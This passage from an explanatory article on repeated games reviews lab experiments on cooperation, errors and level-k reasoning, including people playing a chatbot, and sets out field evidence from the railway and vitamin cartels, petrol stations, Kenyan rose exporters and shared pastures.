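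The design can't fully separate the reasons for a mistake. A student who cooperates after defecting may have forgotten the rule, misunderstood it or been testing the computer. Whatever the reasons, 16 of the 100 students earned less than they would have by making the same move throughout.

Anwar and Georgalos paired people with a less predictable machine, an AI chatbot running on GPT-5.2, in games with δ = 0.8. Without any conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. To isolate the effect of the partner's identity, another group chatted before every round with a human. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who did so with the AI, but the difference was only marginally significant overall and not statistically significant in the last three games. The most common strategy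 was tit-for-tat against a human and unconditional cooperation against the AI, although cooperation was so common that there were few games in which to see whether people playing the AI would have tolerated a defection.

Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected despite their threat to punish, they carried out the threat only about half the time. The proofs assume that players carry out threats whenever doing so is in their interest. If people punish this unreliably, a partner who knew it would have less reason to cooperate.

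### Intelligence and errors

Errors of this kind may also explain why some groups of people cooperate more than others. In papers published in 2019 and 2022, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos found that people with higher intelligence scores cooperated more and earned more in repeated games, apparently because they made fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies.

Mistakes are hard to identify when both players are human, because there is no single best plan to compare their moves with. Proto and colleagues counted a defection right after mutual cooperation as an error. Duffy and colleagues object that a player who defects then may be trying to guess the last round, which their own high scorers did more often. Some apparent mistakes may therefore be deliberate, and researchers can't identify these from the moves alone.

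Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, avoided the problem by having a computer carry out the strategies. Their 394 students played 25 games with δ = 0.75 and the payoffs of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment. Before each game, each student chose one of ten strategies, including always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat, and the computer followed it to the end. In the first and last games, the students also stated how likely they thought their partners were to choose each strategy.

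The study measures how many steps of reasoning about others a person takes. A level-1 player assumes partners pick among the ten strategies at random, and chooses the best reply to that. A level-2 player assumes partners are level-1 players, and chooses the best reply to them. Choices alone can't separate the levels, since two people may both choose to always defect, one because they think all strategies are equally likely and the other because they expect everyone to defect.

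People rarely match either description exactly, so Gill and Rosokha allowed beliefs and choices to fall short of the ideal payoff by up to about 11% or 12%. They chose the tolerance that placed the most people in exactly one level.

| Beliefs and choice fit | First game | 25th game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 15% | 8% |
| Level 2 only | 20% | 33% |
| Both levels | 35% | 26% |
| Neither level | 31% | 34% |

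Among people who fitted only one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of visual patterns were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Experience raised that probability more, by 22 points between the first game and the last. Both results held when Gill and Rosokha changed the tolerance.

More steps of reasoning didn't always lead to more cooperation. When mutual cooperation paid only 32 points, the best replies to random partners were strategies that begin by defecting. Level-2 players expected their partners to use these strategies, and 84% of them chose to always defect in the first game, under a broader classification that assigned the "both" group to one level. When mutual cooperation paid 48, no level-2 player chose a strategy that begins by defecting. Cognitive ability also didn't predict cooperation in these games, where the computer prevented errors.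 This fits Proto and colleagues' conclusion that intelligence raises cooperation mainly by reducing errors.

Choosing a strategy from a list is easier than inventing one, although earlier studies found that people choose similar strategies either way. The increase in level-2 players is harder to interpret, because a student who had met many defectors over 24 games might expect defection without understanding why partners would choose it. That student would state the same beliefs as one who did understand. About a third of the students fitted neither level, even after 25 games.

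## Observations of cartels and other lasting relationships

An experimenter sets the payoffs and the chance of another round, but outside the laboratory researchers have to estimate both. Economists have done this most often for cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high or output low. Courts don't enforce these agreements, and most governments now forbid them, so a member whose partners secretly undercut the agreed price can only threaten to stop cooperating. In the running example, 3 corresponds to a member's profit while the agreement holds, 5 to its profit from undercutting the others, and 1 to its profit under ordinary competition.

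### Price wars on the railways

The most studied cartel is the Joint Executive Committee, a group of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. It operated openly, before Congress outlawed cartels in 1890, but courts would not enforce such agreements. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) describes how the cartel set an official rate and allotted each railway a share of the traffic. Over 328 weeks the rate moved between 12.5 and 40 cents per 100 pounds.

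Demand and costs changed a lot in those years. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railways whenever the ice melted, and new lines opened. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether such changes alone could explain the prices. He estimated demand and pricing together and allowed the railways to switch between cooperative and competitive pricing, without specifying when the switches happened. He rejected the hypothesis that no switches occurred. The table compares the weeks of cooperation he estimated with those in contemporary press reports.

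| Year | Weeks in the data | Cooperative weeks, press reports | Cooperative weeks, Porter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |

In both columns, cooperation fails mainly in 1881, 1884 and 1885, and recovers at least once. This fits the model in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), in which firms stop cooperating for a while after a low price, even though nobody has cheated, and then cooperate again.

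Porter's test shows that pricing behaviour changed, but not what set off the price wars. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared Green and Porter's explanation with that of Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, who argued that cheating is most tempting when demand is high now and likely to fall later. He found "some support" for Green and Porter. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he found that price wars tended to follow unexpected changes in demand, and that expected changes had no effect on pricing.

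Ellison also looked for signs of cheating, such as one railway carrying an unusually large share of the grain, and found little evidence that these signs triggered price wars. This fits the theory poorly, because the committee allotted market shares and a railway that suspected secret discounts would presumably have checked the shares first.

Mariuzzo and Walsh measured surprises more directly, by comparing prices for future delivery of grain in New York with the prices that followed. They confirmed that surprises preceded the breakdowns. Unlike Ellison, they found that the railways also adjusted their profit margins to the predictable opening and closing of the lakes.

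Other economists explain the breakdowns differently. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, model railways that know competition from the lakes will lower demand, and show that full cooperation can't last in the period before the drop. *The JEC Revisited* attributes the breakdowns to the railways' heavy debts. The express delivery companies of the time were all creditors, and their cartel never broke down. A firm with debts falling due may put more weight on cash today, which would act like a lower δ.

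### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow (2004) compared recent international cartels with samples going back to the late nineteenth century. In a 2006 survey, they reported that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse quickly and many others survive for more than ten years. Cheating ends some cartels, but competition from outsiders and changes in the market are bigger problems.

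In a 2011 study of 81 international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels that punished suspected cheats were more likely to break up on their own. In the simplest folk theorem proofs, the threat of punishment deters all cheating and nobody has to carry it out, so frequent punishment may be a sign that a cartel is already failing. Levenstein and Suslow also found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, while changes in market interest rates did not.

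### What the vitamin makers stood to gain by cheating

At the start of the 1990s, the Swiss company Roche and 20 other manufacturers formed cartels in 16 vitamin markets. Six of these collapsed in 1994 or 1995, and prosecutors ended the other ten in 1999. Igami and Sugaya (2021), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, used court records and Roche's internal figures to calculate what members could have gained by cheating.

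The records describe an arrangement close to Friedman's. The members froze their market shares and met every three months to compare reported sales with government trade statistics. Each firm made a given vitamin in only one or two plants, usually in its home country, so exports showed who had sold too much. They had no written plan for punishing cheats, but they told one another that prices would fall again if the agreement ended. When Takeda, a Japanese member, sold too much vitamin C, the three European members threatened to leave, and Takeda gave in.

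A cheat could therefore collect extra profit for three months before the others reacted. Igami and Sugaya assume an annual δ of 0.8. If profits were constant, cheating would then pay only if the extra monthly profit were more than 17 times the monthly profit lost once competition returned. If the statistics had arrived a year late, 4 times would have been enough. In the full model, where demand changes, the vitamin C cartel could not have lasted with a one-year delay.

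With such a high ratio, a cartel is in danger mainly when some member would earn almost as much under competition. Roche was close to this position. It could make a kilogram of vitamin C for about $6, while its partners' costs ranged from about $9 to $11, so it would have had a much larger share of the market in open competition than under its fixed quota. As Chinese producers expanded and demand growth slowed, less of the market was left for the cartel, and Roche's advantage in open competition mattered more. In early calculations with an annual δ of 0.7, Igami and Sugaya estimated that in 1995 Roche could gain about $1.5 million by cheating and would lose about $1.6 million afterwards.

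In simulations, the Chinese expansion and the slowdown in demand could together end the vitamin C cartel, but neither would have ended it alone. The cartels for vitamins A and E and for beta carotene, which faced little or no outside competition, had clear incentives to continue until 1999.

The vitamin C result is less decisive than the paper's abstract suggests. The incentive to collude is the advantage of cooperating over cheating for the member with the least reason to cooperate. According to the abstract, it was probably negative when the cartel collapsed, but the central estimate for that month, August 1995, is positive, at $329,000. The result also depends on δ. With a value below 0.8, the cartel would have been unstable almost from the start, and with a higher one it could have survived. The comparison between markets is stronger evidence, since the same δ separates the cartel that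 collapsed from the three that lasted.

The cartel's members set their 1995 quotas as if Chinese output would stay at its 1994 level. Igami and Sugaya calculate that the cartel could never have started if its members had foreseen the growth in Chinese output. Members who foresee that cooperation will become impossible at some date are in the same position as players who know which round is the last.

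Collusion is usually easier with fewer firms, but Igami and Sugaya found exceptions when they simulated mergers that closed one or two of the vitamin C producers before the cartel began.

| Producers left | Incentive to collude in August 1995 |
|---|---|
| Roche, Takeda, E. Merck and BASF (actual) | $329,000 |
| Roche, Takeda and E. Merck | $485,000 |
| Roche, E. Merck and BASF | $213,000 |
| Roche and Takeda | $342,000 |
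| Roche and BASF | $8,000 |

Cooperation is most fragile when Roche is left with high-cost partners, because every member has to prefer the agreement to competition.

The two cases differ as the theory would predict. The railways had to interpret noisy signals, and their cartel survived price wars. The vitamin makers had accurate but late figures, and nothing like a full price war occurred until a cartel ended for good. The vitamin makers also used simpler threats than theorists recommend. The same companies met in several vitamin markets, but they never threatened to punish cheating in one by cutting prices in another.

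### Petrol stations and rose exporters

Gill and Rosokha report that Han and colleagues (2026) found that petrol-station managers with higher cognitive skill set higher prices. Han and colleagues measured the managers' depth of reasoning with a one-shot game and combined this with survey answers. They attribute the higher prices to level-2 managers expecting rivals to respond to a price cut, which level-1 managers do not. A manager who doesn't expect a response cuts the price to earn 5 instead of 3, overlooking that the 5 will soon become 1.

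This suggests that the link between reasoning and strategy seen in the laboratory also holds in people's jobs, although here cooperation between managers costs motorists money. The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, since skilled managers might also charge more because they judge local demand better.

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, measured incentives without assuming a discount factor. Kenyan rose exporters sell either at auctions in the Netherlands or directly to foreign buyers under informal agreements that courts can't practically enforce. Prices in these relationships stay fairly steady, while auction prices rise sharply at certain times of year. An exporter who keeps delivering to a regular buyer when the auction pays more gives up the difference, so the relationship must be worth at least that much.

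Macchiavello and Morjaria found that the value of relationships between Kenyan rose exporters and their buyers increased with age. When violence after the December 2007 election made it hard for some exporters to deliver, they were most reliable towards buyers they had known for a moderate time, and less reliable towards new and very old ones. If exporters cooperated only because they feared losing future sales, they would have been most reliable in the oldest relationships, which were the most valuable. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain the pattern by reputation. An exporter in a new relationship has little reputation to protect, and one in an old relationship has already convinced the buyer. As in the theory of Kreps and colleagues, exporters work to influence what their partners believe about them.

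### Shared pastures and people who make mistakes

Villagers who share a pasture, forest or irrigation canal face a similar problem. Each gains by taking more than their share, but they will live beside each other for decades. Elinor Ostrom studied many such arrangements, some centuries old, in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the ones that lasted, users typically watched each other or appointed monitors, and penalties began small and grew with repeated offences. Such penalties are more like the lenient strategies people use in noisy experiments than like grim trigger.

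FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality*, a chapter from a work on managing shared natural resources, argues against explaining cooperation by the standard theory of repeated games. The theory requires "hyper-rational" people who can foresee every reaction and never make a mistake. According to the chapter, if people could calculate that well, White would never lose at chess. It also shares other critics' objection that the theory allows too many equilibria. Even the compensation due after an offence can be a matter of convention, with the injured party demanding as much as they expect the offender to concede.

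The chapter describes a model by Jonathan Bendor and colleagues in which people don't plan. They repeat actions that satisfied them and become less likely to repeat those that didn't.

1. One of them defects and gets 5, and so becomes more inclined to defect again.
2. The other gets 0, is dissatisfied and also becomes more inclined to defect.
3. Soon both defect and get 1, which disappoints both and pushes them back towards cooperation.

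Two players can cooperate and, after one defects, appear to punish and then forgive, even if neither makes threats or thinks about the future. Long-lasting cooperation in a village is therefore weak evidence that people calculate in the way the proofs of folk theorems assume.

### Hidden cartels and unknown patience

Economists see only the cartels that somebody exposed. The average duration of five years is therefore too low if stable cartels are better at keeping secrets, and too high if short-lived ones leave fewer traces. The six vitamin cartels that failed had ended years before the prosecutions of 1999, and might have remained unknown without the investigation of the others. Igami and Sugaya note in conference slides that data are also scarce on tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

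Researchers can estimate profits from prices and costs, but they rarely observe the discount factor δ. Igami and Sugaya point out that the δ in their study of vitamin cartels includes the chance that something outside the cartel will end it, and that the heads of vitamin divisions made the decisions. Those managers may have cared about a bonus or a promotion within a few years, so the interest rate their company paid is a poor guide to their patience. Managers may also want to return a rival's restraint or to outperform the rival, and either motive would change the δ that cooperation requires.

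Different theories can also fit the same records. The railway data are consistent with punishment after bad luck and with responses to the seasons, and debt may have played a part. Igami and Sugaya had better evidence because the vitamin makers had discussed what would happen if the agreement ended. Such evidence is rare. When a cartel's threats work, its members never have to carry them out, so researchers can't infer the threats from prices alone.
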